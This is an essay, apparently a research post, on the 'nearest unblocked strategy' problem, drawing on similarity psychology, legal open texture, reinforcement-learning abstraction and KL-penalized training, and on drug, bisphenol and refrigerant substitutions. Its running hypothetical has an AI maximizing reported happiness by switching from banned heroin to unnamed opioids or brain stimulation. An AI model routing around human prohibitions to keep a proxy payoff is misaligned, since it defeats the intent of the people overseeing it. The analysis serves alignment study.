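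$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

Here $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term covers the features the two objects share, the second those only $a$ has, and the third those only $b$ has. The weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can change with the task. In one test, 48 people rated the similarity of pairs of vehicles and another 40 listed each vehicle's features. The ratings rose with the number of shared features (a correlation of 0.68) and fell with the number of features that only one vehicle had (a correlation of −0.36).

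The formula allows $a$ to be more like $b$ than $b$ is like $a$. Tversky argued that people judging how similar $a$ is to $b$ focus on $a$, so its own distinctive features count for more and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that heroin has features worth 10, an obscure opioid has features worth 6, and the two share features worth 5. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the obscure opioid's similarity to heroin is $5 - 0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 5 = 3.2$, while heroin's similarity to the obscure opioid is $5 - 0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.8$.

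Tversky found this asymmetry repeatedly. He asked 69 Israeli students to choose between "North Korea is similar to Red China" and the reverse, and 66 chose the first. For all 21 pairs of countries he tried, most students put the less prominent country first. Two more groups of 77 rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order reversed between the groups, and average ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

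The effect doesn't depend on how people phrase things. In another experiment, 32 people saw two block letters flash up one after the other and said whether they were the same. One letter, the standard, stayed the same throughout each block of trials. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

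These experiments weren't about rules, but they suggest why loopholes so often look obvious afterwards. A ban usually names something famous, such as heroin. Whoever drafts it starts there and tries to think of similar things, but people are bad at searching from the familiar to the obscure. Tversky notes that "leopard" makes people think of "tiger" more often than the reverse, which may be partly because "tiger" is the more common word. Someone who is later shown an obscure replacement starts from the replacement instead and finds it very similar to heroin.

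Human judgments of similarity are also not transitive. In Tversky's example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Each comparison is based on a different feature, as are the steps in the happiness story.

### People also group things by payoff

People group things by payoff when they have a goal, much as machines do, even if they usually think in familiar categories. Barsalou's example is things to take from your home during a fire, which might include the children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. These have hardly any properties in common. The dog has much more in common with other mammals, but most mammals don't belong in the group. Barsalou called such groupings ad hoc categories because people put them together for a purpose and most people rarely think of them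 otherwise.

In Barsalou's first experiment, twelve students read short stories about someone with a goal, such as Roy, who has double-crossed the Mafia and wants to escape being killed. For each story, they circled which of six options counted as ways to achieve the goal, then ranked all six from best example to worst. Their rankings agreed closely, at 0.87 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. But Barsalou had deliberately included eight unclear cases, and for five of them the students split nearly evenly on whether the option belonged (agreement on membership was 0.17, compared with 0.96 for the other items in those sets).

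People can agree about the order of a list and disagree about where the cutoff should be. Someone planning an escape needs only the order, because they will take the option at the top, but someone writing a ban needs the cutoff.

The other experiments show why people seldom name ad hoc categories in bans. Barsalou asked 20 students for the first four examples they could think of in nine ordinary categories, such as fruit and furniture, and nine ad hoc ones, such as "things that are poisonous". The students gave about 20 different answers for each ordinary category and 37 for each ad hoc one. On average, 84% gave the most popular example of an ordinary category, compared with 56% for an ad hoc one. Readers of a rule that named an ad hoc category would share fewer examples of what it covers.

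Ad hoc categories are also harder to remember. In a memory test, 36 students saw 48 words in twelve groups of four. Students whose groups were ordinary categories recalled 58% of the words, compared with 42% for ad hoc categories and 33% for random groups. Students with ad hoc categories remembered at least one word from an average of 7.33 of the twelve groups, the same as students with random groups.

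Recognizing an ad hoc category is even harder for someone who doesn't know the goal. Barsalou showed 24 students sets of four items and asked what category the items belonged to. Everyone found a label for ordinary sets such as apple, orange, banana and peach. For ad hoc sets, students found a label 97% of the time if they had read a story about the relevant goal, and 83% of the time if they hadn't. The labels from twelve students expressed slightly more than two different ideas per set with the story, and nearly six without it. An invigilator who sees a watch, a tissue and a water bottle on a desk is like a student who hasn't read the story, unless he is already thinking about cheating.

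Barsalou tested small groups of undergraduates and chose the categories by hand, so he claimed only that some ad hoc categories behave this way. He also considered whether the ad hoc categories had more members, which would scatter the answers, but argued that familiarity fits the results better. If he is right, ad hoc categories that people use often should become as well established as ordinary ones, as he expected. "Weapons" and "tools" may be examples, since both were on his list of ordinary categories and both group things by what people do with them.

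In a 1985 study, Barsalou found that the best examples of ordinary categories, such as birds, were largely those that most resembled the other members. In categories built around a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet, resemblance mattered little. Something was a better example if it came closer to the ideal for that goal and if people had met it more often in that role. The ideal diet food has the fewest calories, whatever it looks like, so judging foods by that ideal is close to ranking options by payoff.

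So the mismatch is mainly between writing a prohibition and searching for a plan, and one person can do both. A teacher writing "no phones" thinks of phones, but when planning how a pupil might cheat, the same teacher would think of watches, notes on the arm and a friend who coughs, and would group them by what they do for the pupil.

### Where a general word runs out

Even a well-chosen word settles only some cases in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), called this the "open texture" of general rules, a phrase he adapted from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. If a town forbids vehicles in its park, the rule plainly covers the cars, buses and motorcycles that the people who made it had in mind, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car.

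Hart thought that rule-makers face this because they can't foresee every combination of facts and, as a result, their own aim is partly undecided. They wanted peace and quiet in the park, but they never considered whether to give up some of it for children who enjoy toy cars. When the case comes up, someone has to choose, and that choice settles both what the town wanted and what "vehicle" means in this rule. On this account, studying the word or the rule-makers' intentions more closely won't produce the answer, because there isn't one until someone chooses.

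Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, had objected in 1958 to an earlier version of Hart's argument. He imagined patriots who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is surely a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep this one out. Fuller concluded that readers rely on a rule's purpose even when the word seems clear.

The electrode is the reverse of Fuller's truck. It is clearly not a drug, so open texture can't explain why a ban on drugs misses it. But it defeats the ban's purpose, which was to keep anyone from acting directly on the brain's reward circuits. A ban written in familiar concepts can therefore fail when it is unclear whether its word applies, as with the toy car, and also when the word's meaning is clear but it covers the wrong things.

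Hart wanted officials and courts to decide unsettled cases as they arise. That works for a ban on vehicles in a park because a keeper can see a toy car at the gate and refer the question to someone else. People can decide on an optimizer's new option this way only if they see the plan before the optimizer acts on it.

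## How does an optimizer group its options?

Two options are alike to an optimizer when they lead to the same payoff, whatever people call them. For example, a route planner that minimizes travel time treats two roads as interchangeable if they take equally long, even if drivers strongly prefer one of them.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards by trial and error, have worked out what this means for a program that acts step by step. At each step the program is in a state, or situation, and picks an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The value of a state is the total reward the program can expect from there on, usually with later rewards counting for less.

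### What a program can ignore

Many problems have too many states to consider one by one, so a program may treat a group of states as a single state, which researchers call state abstraction. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the existing methods by what two states must have in common before a program merges them. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, summarizes the five rules, each of which allows more merging than the one before it (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the kind of problem described above).

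| The program merges two states if they have the same | Is the best policy for the merged problem still best in the original? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of what comes next, for every action | Yes |
| Value for every action, under every policy | Yes |
| Value for every action, under the best policy | Yes |
| Best action, with the same value | Yes |
| Best action | Not always |

Their example is a small grid in which a state has four features: horizontal position, vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action advances the counter for a penalty of 1, and another advances the colour for a penalty that rises with the colour's number. Neither action ever helps. Under the third rule the program can drop the counter but has to keep the colour, because the colour affects the penalty for advancing it. Under the fourth rule the program can drop the colour too, since advancing it is never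 the best action. With ten colours and ten counter settings, each position on the grid has 100 versions before any merging, 10 under the third rule and 1 under the fourth. The last rule drops even the vertical position, and the program then ends up with a worse policy.

Now suppose the colour is the name of a drug. The program can discard the name as long as it doesn't affect the payoff. If people ban heroin by attaching a penalty of 100 to it, the program has to distinguish heroin from everything else, because heroin's payoff is now lower. But the program can still group an opioid that the ban doesn't name with any other option that has the same payoff.

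Exact ties are rare in practice. *Time-critical and confidence-based abstraction dropping methods* (2025) reports that, in almost every problem, a standard program that merges equivalents as it searches ahead found matching actions but no matching states. *Discovering State Equivalences in UCT Search Trees By Action Pruning* (2025) finds more matches by ignoring poor actions, so two states can merge even if their poor actions differ.

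### A distance built from consequences

Another way round the problem is to measure how close two states are to matching. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, do this with the bisimulation metric, which they first presented in 2004. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chances of leading to equivalent states. The metric gives such pairs a distance of 0, and other pairs a distance that grows with the mismatch:

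$$d(s,s') = \max_{a}\,(w_1 R_a + w_2 K_a)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the two states and $a$ is an action. $R_a$ is the difference between the rewards for taking $a$ in $s$ and in $s'$, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. $K_a$ is the Kantorovich distance between the probability distributions over next states that result from taking $a$ in $s$ and in $s'$. It is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, where moving probability $p$ from state $u$ to state $v$ counts as $p \cdot d(u,v)$. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ determine how much rewards and next states count, and add up to at most 1. Because the formula takes the maximum over $a$, the distance between two states depends only on the action for which they differ most.

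The distance $d$ also appears inside $K_a$, because states are close only if they lead to states that are close. To compute $d$, a program can start with every distance at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until the distances converge.

Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step away counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the same reward now. Ferns and colleagues suggest $w_1 = 1 - \gamma$ and $w_2 = \gamma$, and prove that

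$$|V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le \frac{d(s,s')}{w_1},$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of $s$ under the best policy. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, $w_1$ is 0.1, so two states that are 0.02 apart can differ in value by at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 10. The earlier calculation of what a ban can cost an optimizer simply assumed a limit $L$ on how fast payoff changes with distance. Here $L$ is $1/w_1$, or 10.

States with similar consequences are guaranteed to have similar values, but states with similar values can have different consequences, as with the bakery and the burglary. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing immediately and a reward of 1 on the next step. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, both have a value of 0.9, but the distance between them is 0.18 because their rewards differ in size and timing.

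The metric still depends on action names, since it compares each action only with the action of the same name in the other state. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, let any action match any other. Their example is a cross-shaped map with a reward at the centre and four arms of six squares each. Going south on the northern arm is equivalent to going north on the southern one, yet no two squares are bisimilar, because the actions have different names. With the looser matching, the 25 squares quickly collapse into about six or seven groups, close to one for each distance from the centre. The new distance still limits the difference in value, more tightly than the old one.

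### Models that keep only what pays

A program that plans ahead also needs a model of the world, which predicts what each action will lead to. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines when two models are equally good for planning. The program plans by repeatedly adding the reward for a step to the discounted value it expects afterwards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and ways of valuing states, if they always give the same sum.

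Value-equivalent models can differ in everything except the values they give. If the payoff is reported happiness, a model may predict "very happy" for both heroin and the unnamed opioid without recording which drug it was. But as models have to agree across more policies and ways of valuing states, fewer of them are value-equivalent, until only a perfect description of the environment is left. A program with one narrow measure of success can therefore ignore most of the distinctions people draw, while a program that serves many purposes has to keep more of them. Even then, its choices depend only on the distinctions that affect its payoff.

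A similar idea works for agents built on language models. Before each action, such an agent normally rereads its whole record of what it has seen and done. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, searched for short programs that keep only part of this record. They accepted a program if the agent still succeeded about as often, even if it acted differently. This cut the agent's input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and up to 57% in ScienceWorld, two text-based test environments. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full record, a difference that could easily be chance.

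The language model inside such an agent has still learned from human writing, and the habits it formed before it had a payoff affect which options it finds.

### Search that starts from learned habits

A language model that has learned to predict text already gives every possible answer some probability. Developers then commonly train it to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from those starting probabilities. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse this recipe. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the starting probability of option $x$, $\pi(x)$ its probability after training and $U(x)$ its payoff, training tries to maximize

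$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The first sum is the average payoff. The second is the drift that the KL penalty mentioned earlier limits, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{U(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all options, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

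The exponential arises because shifting probability between options cannot improve the best policy. Adding a small amount of probability to $x$ changes the objective at a rate of $U(x) - \beta\log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x)) - \beta$, so at the best policy this rate must be the same for every option. That makes $\log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ equal to $U(x)/\beta$ plus a constant, which gives the formula. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all the probability on the highest-scoring option, like the simple optimizer in the earlier examples.

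This example reuses the six ways of raising reported happiness, with $\beta = 4$ and made-up starting probabilities typical of a system that mostly does decent things.

| Option | Payoff | Start | After training | A banned | A and B banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Heroin | 100 | 0.1% | 71% | – | – |
| B. Unnamed opioid | 98 | 0.05% | 22% | 76% | – |
| C. Electrical stimulation | 97 | 0.01% | 3% | 12% | 48% |
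| D. Flattering media | 70 | 5% | 2% | 7% | 28% |
| E. Curing a disease | 60 | 50% | 2% | 6% | 23% |
| F. Good parties | 40 | 44.84% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Curing a disease starts out 500 times as likely as heroin. But heroin scores 40 points higher, which multiplies its relative weight by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so it ends up 44 times as likely.

Banning an option sets its probability to zero, and the rest keep their proportions. Korbak and his co-authors describe the same thing for a chatbot that must never swear, where replies with a curse word get probability zero and all the others keep their original probabilities relative to each other. Here B is 6.4 times as likely as C both before and after heroin is banned. A large enough penalty has nearly the same effect. Taking 100 points off heroin divides its weight by about 72 billion, while taking off 20 would leave it with a 1.7% probability.

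The formula depends on each option's payoff and starting probability, not on how similar the options are. The opioid takes over from heroin only because it scores about as well and starts out about as likely. If B were a way of tricking people into ticking "very happy" on a survey, with the same payoff and starting probability, every number in the table would be the same. Similar options often do share both properties. They tend to work the same way, and a model trained on human text will probably give related actions related probabilities, since people write about them in similar ways.

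The formula ranks options by $U(x) + \beta\log\pi_0(x)$, the payoff minus a penalty for being unusual. The penalty is a kind of distance, but it is unrelated to the banned option. Electrical stimulation loses 36.8 points to the penalty and scores 60.2, flattery loses 12 and scores 58.0, and curing a disease scores 57.2. This resembles strategic classification, where people weigh a better result against a penalty for moving, except that here the penalty depends on how rarely the system would have chosen the option anyway.

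Small changes in the habits or in $\beta$ can therefore change which option replaces a banned one. If electrical stimulation had started at one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, it would get less than 1% after the second ban. If $\beta$ were 4.5 instead of 4, curing a disease would lead with 37% after the second ban, ahead of flattery with 34% and electrical stimulation with 28%.

The result also depends on which model the drift is measured from. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO, a popular training method, originally penalized drift from a fixed reference model, but some later variants use the current model instead. Suppose developers train the system on the original payoffs, ban heroin and train again, then ban the unnamed opioid and train a third time, each time penalizing drift only from the latest version. Every round multiplies the probabilities by another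 $e^{U/\beta}$. The opioid gets 89% after the first ban instead of 76%, and electrical stimulation gets over 99.99% after the second instead of 48%. By then, the decent habits the system started with have almost no influence.

Real training only approximates the formula, and papers disagree about how much the penalty matters. In *Target Policy Optimization*'s experiments, the GRPO baseline collapsed without the penalty when rewards were sparse, and its errors increased as training went on. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) drops the penalty, following a suggestion that models do better without it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance.

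### What does "moving along its own value gradient" mean?

People sometimes describe an optimizer as moving along its own value gradient, the direction in which value rises fastest. Taken literally, this applies only where options vary continuously, as drug doses do. It doesn't apply to the six options, because there are no small steps from heroin toward parties.

*Reinforcement Learning by Value-Gradients* (Fairbank, 2008) introduced the value-gradient, the slope of the value, for control problems in which the state varies continuously. A program can follow this slope in small steps to a path that is better than its neighbours. *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients* (2015) works out the slope with respect to the policy's parameters (its adjustable numbers) as well as the state. A program that moves this way goes to the nearest unblocked option. If payoff rises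 with the dose and people ban doses above 10 milligrams, it will stop at exactly 10.

Language model training also follows a gradient, but it adjusts the model's parameters, which changes the probability of each option. In the simplest case, every option has its own parameter. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) shows that training then changes each option's parameter in proportion to the option's current probability times its advantage, which is how much better it scores than average. This change doesn't depend on whether the option resembles another. In a neural network, options share parameters, so a penalty on one can spread to similar options, as described earlier. The exponential formula leaves out this effect because it describes the best policy and not how training proceeds.

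A version called the natural policy gradient gives the same formula. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that each of its steps multiplies an option's probability by an exponential of the step size times the advantage. Adding up the steps, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) does, gives the starting probability times an exponential of the summed values. With fixed payoffs, a total step size of 0.25 has the same effect as $\beta = 4$, so the table shows one moment in a training run. At a total of 0.1, the system would cure diseases 64% of the time and choose heroin 7% of the time. By 0.25, it would choose heroin 71% of the time, with the same payoffs. Very large steps amount to picking the best option. An option that starts at exactly zero stays there, as *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*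 (2026) notes.

Loosely, the phrase means only that an optimizer ends up with more of whatever is rewarded, which can happen without following any slope. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) run many copies of an agent whose model they can't change. At certain points they drop copies that look unpromising and duplicate the better ones. As the number of copies grows, the results approach the exponential formula, even though the model's parameters don't change. With few copies, such a system may never find a rare option. If it drew ten options at random from the starting probabilities in the table, the chance of drawing heroin, the opioid or electrical stimulation at least once would be about 1.6%.

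## When is the replacement the same thing in human eyes?

If the same feature produces both the payoff and the harm, a replacement that scores nearly as well as the banned option is also nearly as harmful, but if separate features produce them, a replacement can keep the payoff without the harm.

If a government bans late fees, a moneylender who charged a crushing one may bring in a "processing fee" of the same size. The lender's income is the borrower's loss, so any fee that earns the lender as much hurts the borrower as much. By contrast, a toymaker who uses red paint containing lead gains no sales from the lead, because customers are paying for the color. If the government bans lead in toys, the toymaker can buy another red paint, and children stop swallowing lead.

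Let $a(x)$ be the amount of the feature that produces option $x$'s payoff, and suppose the payoff is $U(x) = 10\,a(x)$ and the harm is $H(x) = 2\,a(x)$. Harm is then always a fifth of payoff, so an option with a payoff of 100 does 20 units of harm, and a replacement with a payoff of 98 does 19.6. If a ban can lower the optimizer's payoff by at most $Ld$, as in the earlier bound, it can reduce the harm by at most $Ld/5$.

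If the harm depends on some other feature $b$, nobody can tell from the payoff whether the replacement is harmful. The optimizer has no reason to keep or avoid $b$, so the replacement is free of that harm only if the ban rules out $b$ itself or the next-best option happens not to have it. The replacement may also have a third feature that hurts people in a way nobody considered when writing the ban.

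Replacements therefore fall into three groups. An equivalent replacement does the harm that made people ban the original. A harmless replacement doesn't do that harm or any other serious one. A third kind avoids the original harm but causes a new one. Opioids, a plastics ingredient and refrigerants provide well-documented examples.

### Fentanyl and the nitazenes

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain. It is 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, according to *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. US law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, includes heroin and is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Fentanyl is in Schedule II because it has medical uses.

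Until 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) controlled fentanyl's chemical relatives one at a time, and traffickers kept coming up with new ones. In February 2018, DEA issued a temporary order that put a whole class of them in Schedule I. The order defined the class by chemical structure alone, as substances that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five types of structural change. DEA's premise was that drugs with similar structures have similar effects. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office that a definition based on effects would have left the legal status of every new substance unclear until someone tested it.

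Law enforcement reports of fentanyl relatives that DEA had not scheduled by name then fell from 7,058 in 2016–17 to 787 in 2018–19. But DEA had scheduled 11 of these substances by name shortly before the order, and the later figure leaves out 5,065 reports of those 11. The earlier figure probably includes them. If so, the comparable later figure is 5,852, a fall of about 17%. GAO did not try to establish what caused the drop.

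Some traffickers may have gone back to fentanyl itself, although selling it was already a crime. In 2018, deaths involving fentanyl rose in the United States while deaths involving its chemical relatives fell. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* gives federal sentencing figures of 895 fentanyl cases in fiscal year 2019 and 3,639 in 2024, though these counts also depend on how hard police and prosecutors pursue the drug.

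The supply route changed too. *The Evolving Regulatory Landscape for Fentanyl* reports that China had controlled fentanyl and some relatives by name since at least 1996, and that it introduced its own class-wide ban in May 2019. US customs seizures of fentanyl and its relatives arriving from China fell from 352 in fiscal year 2018 to 10 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020, while seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. GAO could not tell how much of this was due to China's law, since seizures had been falling for 16 months before it took effect. Still, the same drug arriving by another route is a near neighbour in almost every sense, as is heroin administered by people the AI pays in Yudkowsky's story.

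Around the same time, a different family of opioids reached the street. Chemists at a Swiss drug company made the nitazenes in the 1950s as painkillers, but no regulator approved one. According to *Nitazenes*, hardly anyone outside opioid research knew of them before 2019, though an outbreak in Moscow killed ten people in 1998 and one person in Utah made some in 2003. Around 2019, one of them turned up in Europe, Canada and the United States.

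*Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* calls nitazenes the most prevalent new synthetic opioids outside the fentanyl family, and reports that researchers have associated the American and Chinese class bans with the rise of such drugs. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* makes the stronger claim that restrictions on fentanyl led to the nitazenes. The timing is consistent with that claim, but nobody knows what traffickers would have sold without the bans.

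Nitazenes have a different core structure from fentanyl, so a class defined by changes to fentanyl doesn't include them. But DEA describes them as having a similar pharmacological profile to fentanyl and morphine, since all of them activate the same opioid receptor. Opioids produce the pain relief and euphoria that buyers want, and they also slow breathing, which is how overdoses kill. A seller looking for a drug that customers will buy as readily as fentanyl will therefore tend to end up with one that can kill in the same way.

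Nitazenes are an equivalent replacement, and officials have treated them as one. DEA is scheduling them a few at a time, as it once did with fentanyl's relatives. It gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to add seven, and it added two others that August. A March 2026 bill listed in the Congressional Record's *Controlled Substances Act* index would make the controls on nitazenes permanent.

### Laws against "substantially similar" drugs

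In 1986 Congress passed the Federal Analogue Act to cover new drugs before they were listed. Prosecutors can treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it and it passes two tests. First, its structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. Second, its effect must be substantially similar or stronger, or the seller must claim or intend that it is.

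Goodman complained that "similar" means nothing until someone says in what respect. The Act specifies two respects, form and effect, but it doesn't define how similar a substance must be, and prosecutors have to argue the point again in each case. They usually need several expert witnesses, and they told GAO that different juries can reach opposite conclusions about the same substance. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* adds that some new drugs may not meet the tests, because their effects are unpredictable or combine those of several kinds of drug.

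A nitazene would probably fail the structure test if prosecutors compared it with fentanyl, however similar their effects. They would have to compare it with another nitazene already on a schedule. A law that requires similarity in both structure and effects does not cover a replacement that is similar in only one.

Under the 2018 order, prosecutors could avoid this argument for the fentanyl family, because they only had to show that a substance fitted the definition. Criminal justice and civil rights groups objected that prosecutors no longer had to prove the substance had any effect, so someone could go to prison over a harmless compound. By December 2020, prosecutors had used the order in only eight cases, so there was little evidence either way.

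### Bans that catch harmless options

This objection is about over-inclusive bans, which cover options that the people who wrote them would have been happy to allow. The nearest unblocked strategy argument is about the opposite error, where a ban is under-inclusive because it misses options that the people who wrote it would have wanted to forbid.

DEA had already made the second mistake with two chemical relatives of fentanyl. In 1985, it temporarily banned benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl because their structures resembled those of controlled drugs and they had appeared on the illicit market. Further evaluation found no evidence that people would abuse them, and DEA lifted the ban in 1986. The 2018 definition leaves out the structural changes that produce these two compounds.

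Other relatives of fentanyl are medicines. By 2021, DEA had scheduled by name 31 relatives that would otherwise have fitted the class ban's definition, and it had put five of them in Schedule II because doctors use them. One of the five is remifentanil, a painkiller used during surgery. If it had been discovered after the class ban, it would have gone straight into Schedule I. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is outside the fentanyl family, but it is similar in structure to the opioid oxycodone, which has the opposite effect.

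The evidence on the rest of the class is thin. Health officials had evaluated 15 of its members by March 2021, and all 15 activated opioid receptors and had a high potential for abuse. But DEA chose which ones to submit from those it had identified through forensic laboratory reports. Drugs that traffickers already find worth selling are weak evidence about the thousands of others. Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years and an Act* (2026) reports an estimate from Food and Drug Administration officials that the class could contain nearly 24 million chemicals, depending on which variations they count.

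In July 2025, Congress made the class ban permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that critics consider the definition both too broad and too narrow, because it may cover inactive substances while leaving out dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl. A 2019 bill would have defined the class by action on the opioid receptor instead, covering nitazenes but also morphine.

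A class-wide ban on nitazenes could be the same mistake. *A µ-opioid receptor superagonist analgesic with minimal adverse effects* reports a new nitazene as a possible treatment for pain and opioid addiction. If that finding holds up, the useful effects of these drugs can be separated from their harms more than the street versions suggest.

Gaps in a ban are also easier to discover than harmless substances it covers by mistake. Traffickers look for whatever the ban misses, and police laboratories and coroners eventually reveal what they found. Nobody has a comparable motive to search for the harmless substances, and the ban makes that search harder. DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the fentanyl class, but several research organizations told GAO that the paperwork for Schedule I drugs discourages such work and that getting every approval can take more than a year.

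### Bisphenol A and its replacements

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) in hard plastics such as food containers and in the coatings inside food cans. *Regrettable Substitutes and the Brain* recounts that researchers linked BPA to cancers, diabetes and reproductive problems, and that in the 2000s various governments banned it from some products, especially baby bottles. The label "BPA-free" is now almost everywhere and is accurate, but manufacturers often replaced BPA with close chemical relatives, mainly bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF). Researchers call this regrettable substitution.

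Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed 32 studies of the two replacements. Most of the studies looked at hormonal activity and found that BPS and BPF acted much like BPA, with potencies of the same order of magnitude. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* gives average oestrogen-like potencies of 1.07 times BPA's for BPF and 0.32 times for BPS. But in tests on a different type of receptor, in the cell membrane, BPS was at least as potent as the body's own oestrogen.

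Twenty-five of the 32 studies used only cells or other laboratory preparations. They are good evidence that the replacements act on the same hormones as BPA, but much weaker evidence of how much the replacements harm people. A US study mentioned in *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* detected BPA in 96% of urine samples, BPS in 89% and BPF in 67%, so people are widely exposed to the replacements and still exposed to BPA.

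Whether people see BPS as "the same thing" as BPA depends partly on which harm they have in mind. The review *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects* concludes that BPS is probably worse than BPA for the reproductive system and about as bad for weight and metabolism, but less likely to damage DNA, weaken the immune system or promote one type of breast cancer. It still recommends the same legal restrictions for both. *Effects of Bisphenol A on the Risk of Developing Obesity* reports that BPS and BPF are more stable than BPA and can persist longer in the environment, which may be an additional harm.

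It is less clear with BPA than with opioids that one feature produces both the payoff and the harm, since people don't buy water bottles for their effect on hormones. But BPA's replacements have similar structures and physical properties, which is presumably why they can be used in its place, and *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates* gives the same similarity as a reason they may affect the same hormones.

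But a coating can apparently work without much of the harm. *An insight into bisphenol A, food exposure and its adverse effects* describes studies in which coating materials based on another relative, tetramethyl bisphenol F, showed low hormonal activity, though it says more research is needed. Industry has also adopted plastics made without bisphenols, and *Tetramethyl Bisphenol F* lists polypropylene and polyethylene among them.

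So manufacturers probably kept the harm by choosing close chemical relatives of BPA, which may have been cheaper to switch to than an unrelated material. The harm came with the similar chemical structure here, whereas in the opioid case it came with the payoff. A ban on every bisphenol would have stopped the switch to BPS and BPF, but it would also have banned tetramethyl bisphenol F, which may be one of the better replacements.

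### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were for decades the standard coolant in refrigerators and air conditioners. They work as coolants because they evaporate and condense at convenient temperatures, and they destroy ozone because they carry chlorine into the upper atmosphere. A coolant can have one of these properties without the other.

Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol and later agreed to phase them out. Manufacturers turned partly to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which contain chlorine but do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. HCFCs were a weaker version of the same problem, and governments put them on the phase-out list too. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes the Protocol as now completing the HCFC phase-out.

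The replacements have succeeded against ozone depletion, the harm the Montreal Protocol was meant to address. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from the environmental policy institute IGSD, reports that the ozone layer is on the path to recovery by 2066.

But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN body that administers the treaty, reports in *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) that by 2016 HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year, mostly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, but also because people were buying more cooling appliances. Researchers projected that, without further limits, emissions would rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

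The warming from HFCs was a new harm only in the sense that the ban didn't cover it. CFCs are greenhouse gases too, and tonne for tonne they are mostly stronger than the HFCs that replaced them. The Protocol's limits were meant to protect ozone, so they gave manufacturers no reason to prefer a coolant that was also easier on the climate.

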